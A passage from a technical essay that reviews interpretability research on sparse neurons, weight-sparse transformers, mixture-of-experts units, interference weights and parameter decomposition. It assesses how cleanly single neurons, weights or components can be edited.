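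The learning rate determined whether training produced mostly polysemantic or mostly monosemantic neurons, and the loss was the same either way. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron from firing unless its input is strong.

This suggested starting every bias at about −1. No neuron fires at that value, so training can't begin. The researchers therefore let the biases drift back towards zero until neurons started to fire, and stopped the drift halfway through training. The network then ended up highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried.

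The success depended on several conditions. Training used squared error, the loss that Bricken and colleagues exempt from their argument. Features also had to be rare. Monosemantic neurons became scarcer as the average number of features present approached 64, the number of inputs, and there were almost none at 128. The layer also needed enough neurons. With more than 512 neurons, the number of features, the more monosemantic networks had lower loss, but with 256 to 512 they did slightly worse than polysemantic ones. The researchers tried to reduce the computation that wide layers need by removing connections at random, but this raised the loss considerably.

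Even the cleanest networks, which had 64 inputs, kept 65 neurons that fired for most features. Networks with 32 inputs had 33 such neurons, and those with 128 inputs had 130. Together these neurons adjust how confident the network is in its output, so deleting one would slightly disturb nearly everything the network does.

### Eight neurons out of 8,192

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied strict sparsity to a model that reads English and trains on the ordinary next-token loss. Its MLP layers compute

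$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x))$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The layer's output is then a sum of at most $K$ columns of $V_{\text{out}}$.

The model has five layers, and the vector for each token has 256 entries. The researchers trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. They trained 35 versions, with MLP layers between one and 64 times as wide as the token vector, and either let at most 8, 16, 32 or 64 neurons fire or set no limit. Their main version has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which eight fire on each token, compared with hundreds in the model that Geva and colleagues studied.

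The researchers compared the neurons with those of dense models, in which any number may fire, using an AutoInterp score. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes a description of a neuron from the text that activates it most. Using only that description, the model then judges whether the neuron fires on each of 20 new examples, ten of which make it fire. The score is the share of correct judgements, averaged over 100 random neurons.

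| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight neurons fire | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The descriptions of dense neurons are only slightly better than guessing, which would score 0.5. Making the dense layer eight times wider raises the score by 0.06, and restricting the wide layer to eight active neurons raises it by another 0.20, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity.

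This result weakens Bricken and colleagues' argument but doesn't refute it. It looks like a counterexample because the model trains on cross-entropy, but the model allows eight neurons to fire rather than the one in their extreme case, and children's stories probably contain far fewer features than the web. A high score also doesn't prove that neurons are monosemantic.

### What the sparsity costs

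The dense model that predicts the stories equally well needs only 1,024 neurons per layer, so the sparse model pays with eight times the MLP width. Over all 35 versions, a simple formula fits the loss well:

$$L = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

Here $M$ is the layer's width as a multiple of 256, and $K$ is the number of active neurons. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6 percent, and halving the number of active neurons raises it by about 1 percent. To keep the loss constant, the width must be roughly inversely proportional to $K^{0.4}$, so going from 64 active neurons to eight takes about 2.3 times the width.

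Korznikov and colleagues describe this as a moderate expansion, and it is, but it starts from a model that is already sparse. If a large model also needed MLP layers eight times as wide as those of its dense equivalent, it would have almost six times as many weights in total. The layer also has to compute all 8,192 activations before it can pick the top eight, so it saves computation only on the output side.

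Wider layers also leave more neurons almost unused. The researchers restarted inactive neurons with random weights every 1,000 training steps, but with 16,384 neurons and eight active, 22.9 percent still almost never fired, compared with 3.5 percent in the main version.

### Squeezing the sparse layer into a dense one

The sparse model can also show what happens to clean neurons when there is less room for them. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of the model's middle layer from the same inputs. The copy was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

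Averaged over the times a given sparse neuron fired, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of the dense neurons' activity. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent of what a given dense neuron responded to. These figures are consistent, because there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, and 8 × 20 is 160.

One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with nothing obvious in common. They respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and promote body parts, verbs, words like "again", and expressions of time.

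If 20 dense neurons carry 80 percent of a feature, each carries about 4 percent. Deleting one would weaken the feature only slightly, and would weaken many of the 150 or so other features by a similar amount. This would explain why deleting single neurons in ordinary models often seems to have no effect.

Deleting all 20 neurons would remove most of the feature. But if features shared neurons at random, about 2,700 of the other 8,191 features would lose at least one of their own 20 neurons. Most of these would lose only about 4 percent, which the network might well tolerate. A second such edit would again weaken a third of all features, and the damage would add up. Korznikov and colleagues didn't delete any dense neurons, so this is a prediction from their figures.

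The figure of 150 may also be too high. Eight sparse neurons fire on each token, so a dense neuron that contributes to only one of them is counted toward all eight. The same problem affects their finding that sparse neurons which often fire together map to overlapping sets of dense neurons. Two sparse neurons that always fired together would appear to use the same dense neurons even if the copy kept them entirely separate. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, by contrast, tended to keep features that often occur together at right angles.

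The weights give better evidence of sharing. A dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. The copy was trained on squared error, so the preference for sharing that Bricken and colleagues found in cross-entropy can't explain its polysemantic neurons, and a shortage of neurons is the more likely cause.

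### Recovering known neurons afterwards

The sparse model's units are known in advance, so it can also be used to test Anthropic's alternative. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the middle layer's output. They also trained a transcoder, a similar network that predicts the layer's output from its input. Both were set to the correct number of units and the correct number active.

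They then looked for the learned direction closest to each neuron's output column. The average cosine similarity was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. Subtracting that direction would weaken a neuron with average similarity by the square of that similarity, about 22 percent with the autoencoder and 50 percent with the transcoder. The transcoder still matched the neurons more closely when they varied the number of active units and the type of sparsity. Neither method's directions could replace the neurons themselves, and someone editing an ordinary model wouldn't know the correct settings.

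### Deleting a sparse neuron

The sparse design guarantees that zeroing a neuron's column in $V_{\text{out}}$ changes nothing in a text where the neuron never fires, and the average neuron fires on at most about one token in 1,000. One neuron in the middle layer fires on 0.03 percent of tokens, mostly the word "lesson" in phrases like "learned a lesson". An editor can list and check every place where it fires in a large collection of stories.

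As with SoLU, the result depends on how the editor deletes the neuron. If the editor instead sets the activation to zero before TopK, TopK selects the ninth-strongest neuron in its place, and that neuron adds its own column.

The evidence that a neuron has one meaning when it fires is good but incomplete. The AutoInterp test took its ten active examples from the neuron's whole range of activations, which is better than using only the strongest, but it was more likely to choose stronger ones. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on 100 tokens with one meaning and at strength 1 on 1,000 tokens with another. Only half the active examples would show the second meaning, although 1,000 of the 1,100 tokens have it. Even with a score of 0.866, about 27 percent of the active examples would not fit the description if all the wrong judgements concerned active examples.

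Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One fires on the colon or dash before a surprising object, as in "something they had never seen before: a dead bird". At half its maximum activation, it still fires around strange discoveries, but at a tenth, it fires on tokens such as the "It" in a sentence about how foolish it was to throw a telephone away. It fires on 0.45 percent of tokens, several times the average. TopK always keeps the eight strongest activations, even when they are weak, so when no neuron fits a token well, some of those that fire are probably only loosely related to it.

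Their causal tests are much narrower. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98 percent. Keeping 11 neurons and setting all others to zero preserves 95 percent of that probability. Removing those 11 leaves about a fifth of it, while removing 11 random neurons has almost no effect. But at most about one neuron in 100 fires anywhere in this prompt, so 11 random ones will usually all be silent. Eleven other active neurons would have been a fairer comparison.

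Fifteen more prompts gave similar results. The median was 12 neurons across all the prompts that reached the 95 percent mark. These small sets sometimes left out other neurons that could make the same prediction. For example, three neurons were enough to make the model predict "mirror" after a girl brushes her hair, but removing them left 90 percent of the probability.

In their only edit to a single neuron, Korznikov and colleagues forced a hunger neuron in the same prompt to −5 times its activation. "Eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while "spin" and "wonder" became more likely. This effect is predictable, but ReLU never produces negative activations, so the edit pushed the layer into a state that never occurs in normal use. The researchers didn't delete the neuron and measure the loss on other stories. That experiment would be easy to run, since they have released all 35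 models, and it would be the first proper test of specificity for this design.

### A larger relative

The model is also tiny, and its developers acknowledge that it lacks abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world. In *TopK Language Models* (2025), Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues had tried a related design with up to 24 layers and 20 billion tokens of educational web text. They applied TopK to the hidden state instead of the MLP neurons, keeping 64 of its 2,048 coordinates in all but the last two layers.

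Performance fell more than Takahashi and colleagues suggest by calling the accuracies competitive. Perplexity rose from 9.3 to 11.6, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64 to 33 percent, not far above guessing.

Their coordinates responded to a narrower range of words than those of ordinary models, and adding a constant to a single coordinate could steer a story towards work or history. But when they raised the coordinate for numbers, the story became a list of number words with hardly any grammar. They give examples of these effects but don't measure what else changed.

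### Experts as units

Many of the largest language models already leave most of their neurons idle for any given token, to run faster. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Deleting a neuron inside an expert can only affect texts where the router picks that expert, which limits the damage.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that expert neurons are also less polysemantic. They tried to detect 58 concepts from the activation of one neuron at a time, and this worked better in mixture-of-experts models than in dense ones, especially when the router picked a small share of the experts. The comparison favours experts because it used only tokens that the router had sent to the expert and took the best result from all experts. A neuron that separates two concepts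 among those tokens may still respond to a third.

Whole experts are less convincing as units. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found the 20 features that best predict when the router picks a given expert, and sorted them by meaning. They fell into about 11 groups on average, compared with the one group expected for an expert with a single subject and the roughly 17 expected for random features. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports that removing one expert from a layer didn't reliably harm the concept linked to it more than removing a comparable expert did.

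Removing groups of experts has larger effects, but they are seldom specific. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, chose six groups of 16 experts in Command A+, a model with 218 billion weights, and wrote down what each should affect before removing any. Only the Arabic group passed their strictest test, which required the worst side effect to be at most a third of the intended effect. Removing it raised the loss by 1.80 on Arabic, but also by 0.43 on English, which raised English perplexity by about half. That is too large a side effect for an editor who wants to remove only Arabic.

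The strongest effects come from neurons chosen individually across many experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries (2026)*, removing the neurons that ranked highest for code cut scores on two programming tests to 0.4 percent or less in all six models. By design, the removed sets included neurons that also ranked highly for other subjects. The experiment therefore shows that the sets cover neurons the models need for code, but an editor who removed them would have to expect damage to other subjects too.

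## Setting most weights to zero during training

Even when only a few neurons may fire, each one can still read from and write to every coordinate of the hidden state. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI limited the weights instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Some behaviours of these models depend on so few weights that a person can follow every one, but the models need far too much compute to replace ordinary ones.

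### How training enforces the zeros

Ordinary training changes every weight a little at each step. Gao and colleagues add an operation after each step that keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training still computes how the loss depends on the zeroed weights, so a useful one can grow back and replace another. The number of weights kept starts high and falls over the first half of training. They also limit activations, but less strictly, allowing about a quarter to be non-zero at each point in the network.

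Setting most weights to zero favors features that line up with individual coordinates, even in the vector that passes between layers. A neuron needs 500 weights to read a feature spread over 500 coordinates, but only one to read a feature on a single coordinate. In an ordinary transformer, the vector between layers has no privileged basis, but in a sparse one, rotating it would fill the weight matrices with non-zero numbers.

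Gao and colleagues also widened models while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. The wider models predicted text better and used fewer connections per task. This fits the toy networks, where features had to share neurons because there were more features than neurons.

### A circuit for closing a string

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks for the models, which process Python code. Each task offers a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, matching the one that opened it.

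The method for finding a task's circuit attaches a switch to each node, which can be a neuron, an attention channel or a coordinate that a layer reads or writes. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data. The weights then stay fixed during a second round of training to find the fewest nodes that keep the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token. An on-off switch has no useful derivative, so this training uses the derivative of a smooth curve instead.

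The string circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges, where an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer write to two coordinates of the opening quotation mark's vector. One coordinate is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first coordinate to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. A positive copy makes the double closing mark more likely, and a negative copy the single one.

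Performance on the tasks survives when only such circuits are kept, and is ruined when they are removed from the model. Their coverage is therefore good, but neither test measures specificity. The two neurons and the two attention channels they feed have 41 non-zero weights connecting them to the rest of the network, and 32 of those weights are not involved in closing these strings. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes, but not all, have a single meaning across the whole training data.

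One test on ordinary code did resemble an edit. Zeroing the query that makes the attention head attend to the opening quotation mark raised the average loss by about 0.00015. That increase is small, but the damage could still have been concentrated on closing quotation marks.

The circuits do better on predictability. In a second task, the model has to close either a flat list or a list inside another list. Its circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, so a very long nested list should dilute the average, and stray open brackets in a comment should inflate it. Both changes caused errors as predicted, and dilution also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These predictions were about new inputs, not edits, but few methods for reading neurons have passed a comparable test.

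This second circuit is also much harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217.

### Smaller circuits and a much larger bill

On average over the 20 tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Counting edges favours the sparse model somewhat, because two connected layers in a dense model have an edge between every pair of nodes. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable yet Unfaithful*, counted nodes instead, using models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference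 was smaller than on the other tasks.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of equal ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save almost no time. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement but think sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

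They therefore tried to use a sparse model to understand a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model. Before each attention and MLP block, a "bridge" translated activations in both directions between the models. During training, they also ran hybrids that began in one model and finished in the other, and penalised any difference between the hybrids' predictions and the dense model's.

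An editor can then choose a change to a readable coordinate in the sparse model and translate it into a direction in the dense model. When the researchers changed the coordinate for quotation marks from double to single, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar attempt to make it end a line with a colon instead of a line break had a weaker effect. Both demonstrations used a tiny model and changed activations for particular prompts rather than weights. The dense model also still had to be edited along a direction rather than at a single neuron.

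### Circuits that the full model does not use

Drori found a more basic problem: pruning can produce a tidy circuit that the full model doesn't use. One test used a nonsense rule that the next word should be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule more than 95 percent of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

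Another task used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. In the examples used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from the first name's gender or from the opposite of the second's. When both people had the same gender, the full model still gave the correct pronoun a probability of 81 percent, so it must have used the first name. Many of the pruned circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero in these cases, as expected if they used the second name.

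An editor who deleted one of these circuits could miss the nodes the model relies on. Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed after pruning, including one that responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit. The final normalisation layer contributes to the problem because it magnifies the weak signal from a small circuit, much as LayerNorm does after SoLU.

These findings are evidence against the pruning method more than against sparse weights. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their average values, which gave smaller circuits but, in hindsight, perhaps less faithful ones. When average values were used, even the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she" needed about 100 nodes.

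A commenter on Drori's post had seen the same thing while working on a different way of dividing up weights. Someone free to choose which nodes to delete can pick ones that matter but cancel each other out, and so get almost any result from a small circuit. The commenter suspected, without having checked, that recent work on neurons has this flaw too. The neuron circuits that Arora and colleagues found in Llama are probably less affected, because the team ranked neurons by estimated contribution instead of training a mask to get the right answer.

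### Describing one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but someone editing the network also needs to know what that weight does everywhere else. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short rule can describe when a weight matters across all kinds of text.

They set one MLP weight to zero, run the model on a large sample of text, and record where its predictions change most. A language model reads those places and writes 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule, they leave the weight at zero except where the rule holds:

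$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{rule}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{intact}}$ is the normal loss, $L_{\text{deleted}}$ is the loss without the weight, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds. A recovery of 1 means the weight was needed nowhere else. The inverse is the same measure with the weight restored only where the rule does not hold, and it should be close to 0. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse.

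A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and holds for no more than half of all tokens. A rule that picked tokens at random would score about the share of tokens it picked, which the second condition limits to 0.5. For the *import* and *from* rule, recovery was 100 percent and the inverse was 0.

The share of weights that pass depends heavily on which text the test uses. These are percentages of the non-zero weights sampled from each model:

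| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new piece of text | Ten new pieces (robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The robust measure requires a weight's average score over ten new pieces of text to reliably exceed the threshold. It is the best of the three because it excludes weights that passed thanks to a lucky choice of text. The paper's abstract says that 12 to 31 percent of a sparse model's weights are interpretable, but this range matches none of the three measures and the paper doesn't explain it. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), a conference abstract that evidently describes the same study, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones.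 Those figures match the results of the test on one new piece of text.

The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing because it appeared whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although the percentages differed by up to about 30 points. Even in the sparse models, 85 to 90 percent of the non-zero weights fail the robust test.

Some of these failures reflect the test's limits. Many weights have effects too small to measure, and about a quarter of those with larger effects in the sparse models pass. The rules are also crude, since most use only one token. One weight in the string circuit scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, because an opening quotation mark can look exactly like a closing one. It scored 0.83 when the rule could also use the previous eight tokens.

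The percentage of non-zero weights that are readable also doesn't show how many readable weights there are. Drori's two models have the same architecture, but about 98 percent of the sparse one's weights are zero. By our arithmetic, a million weight positions would contain about 1,900 readable weights in the sparse model and 15,000 in the dense one. But an editor also has to worry about the unreadable weights, and the sparse model would have only about 18,000 of those, compared with 985,000 in the dense one.

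### Whether a readable weight is safe to edit

In these models, weights can be finer units than neurons. One neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined its 20 strongest input weights and found that some raise its activation for "said" and "whispered", some lower it for "thought" and "believed", and others respond to punctuation. Deleting the neuron would remove all these effects, while changing one input weight might alter only the neuron's response to "thought".

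The test also comes closer to measuring side effects than most research on single neurons does. If a weight scores 0.75 or more, most of the average damage from deleting it falls where the rule predicts. An editor could therefore use the rule to decide where to look for changes.

This doesn't yet make the weight safe to edit. A rule may hold for up to half of all tokens, and it may list tokens with nothing in common. One published rule checks whether the current token is "th", "ode" or "b". A weight can thus pass while serving several unrelated purposes. The loss is also an average, so a deletion could make one behaviour worse and another better without appearing to affect either.

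A bigger difficulty is that removing a whole behaviour would mean deleting many weights, most of which have no reliable description. Deleting the weight for *import* and *from* changes the average loss by only 0.00042, and the model presumably still writes import statements. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim delete weights only one at a time, and only to describe them, so their results don't show what happens when an editor removes a group. They also point out that knowing when a weight matters is different from knowing what it computes.

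### Connections that may be only noise

Dense models may have few readable weights partly because many connections between their features serve no purpose. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these connections interference weights. Each one usually depends on many of the numbers stored in the model.

The toy network with three features in two hidden units shows where they come from. Its effective connections from inputs to outputs are the entries of $W^T W$:

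$$W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The task needs only the three 1s, which connect each feature to itself. The six entries of −½ are interference from overlap between the features' directions. The network produces all nine entries from six stored weights, so an editor can't set one of the −½ entries to zero without changing any of the other eight.

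To see which connections are interference, Olah and colleagues trained two copies of a larger toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starting points. The useful connections were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference connections in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy network, the two kinds overlapped in size, so interference could not be reliably recognised by small weights alone. They describe the work as very preliminary, comparable to a few minutes of results at a lab meeting.

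Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, later found an example in a one-layer language model with 2.9 million weights. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" makes "utions" more likely as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this connection makes predictions worse whenever it affects them.

They wrote out all the direct connections among the model's tokens, positions, learned features and outputs, about 331 million in total. Removing the 70 percent with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only about 0.01. However, 47.6 percent of the connections in a random sample lowered the loss on average. That would be more than 50 helpful connections for every stored weight, although some of them probably looked helpful by chance. This may be why editing one stored weight in a dense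 model disturbs so much else. The researchers note that removing a single connection doesn't correspond to any edit of the original weights.

Sparse training avoids this by limiting the number of connections. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the sparse models' developers calls this their big advantage because it guarantees that there are no interference weights, but says it comes at a "terrible cost" in training. The guarantee covers only connections between neurons and coordinates, so if a neuron still has two meanings, one weight can connect unrelated features.

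### Splitting dense weights into learned parts

Parameter decomposition keeps the dense model and looks for better units inside its weight matrices. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original. It favours components that are simple and tries to need only a few of them for any given input. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, is cheaper because it splits each matrix separately into rank-one pieces:

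$$W = u_1 v_1^T + u_2 v_2^T + u_3 v_3^T + \dots + \Delta$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, $v_i$, and writes another direction, $u_i$, to its output. Training keeps the remainder, $\Delta$, small. ROME inserts a fact by adding a piece of this form, whereas decomposition looks for pieces already in the matrix. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate computations on features in superposition.

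A second network gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 to determine which pieces a token needs. The method then multiplies every piece by a number between its $g$ and 1, and training requires the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. Pieces with an importance of 0 can therefore be fully present, partly present or absent, in any combination.

Testing different combinations of deletions guards against the cancellation that can mislead pruning. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary if they were only deleted together. Deleting either one alone changes the output by 5, so both matter. Stochastic decomposition picks its combinations at random. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) also search for the combinations that do the most damage, and train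 the pieces to withstand them.

Braun and colleagues applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Earlier versions of the method had recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, and researchers had tried the stochastic version on one layer of GPT-2, but nobody had decomposed a full language model this way. Braun and colleagues report that people can interpret the pieces about as well as the features of transcoders. Some pieces also describe computations that span several attention heads. As a proof of concept, they used what they had learned about the pieces to rewrite the part of the model that predicts emoticons by hand, and they report that the change was predictable.

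That edit changed the weights of a dense model, and neither the sparse circuits nor the descriptions of single weights have led to such an edit. But the model is less than a hundredth the size of the Llama model used in many of the editing experiments, and each new model needs its own decomposition. The pieces of a decomposition also depend on how training balances simplicity against accuracy, and Braun and colleagues are not confident that they have found the best way to balance the two.
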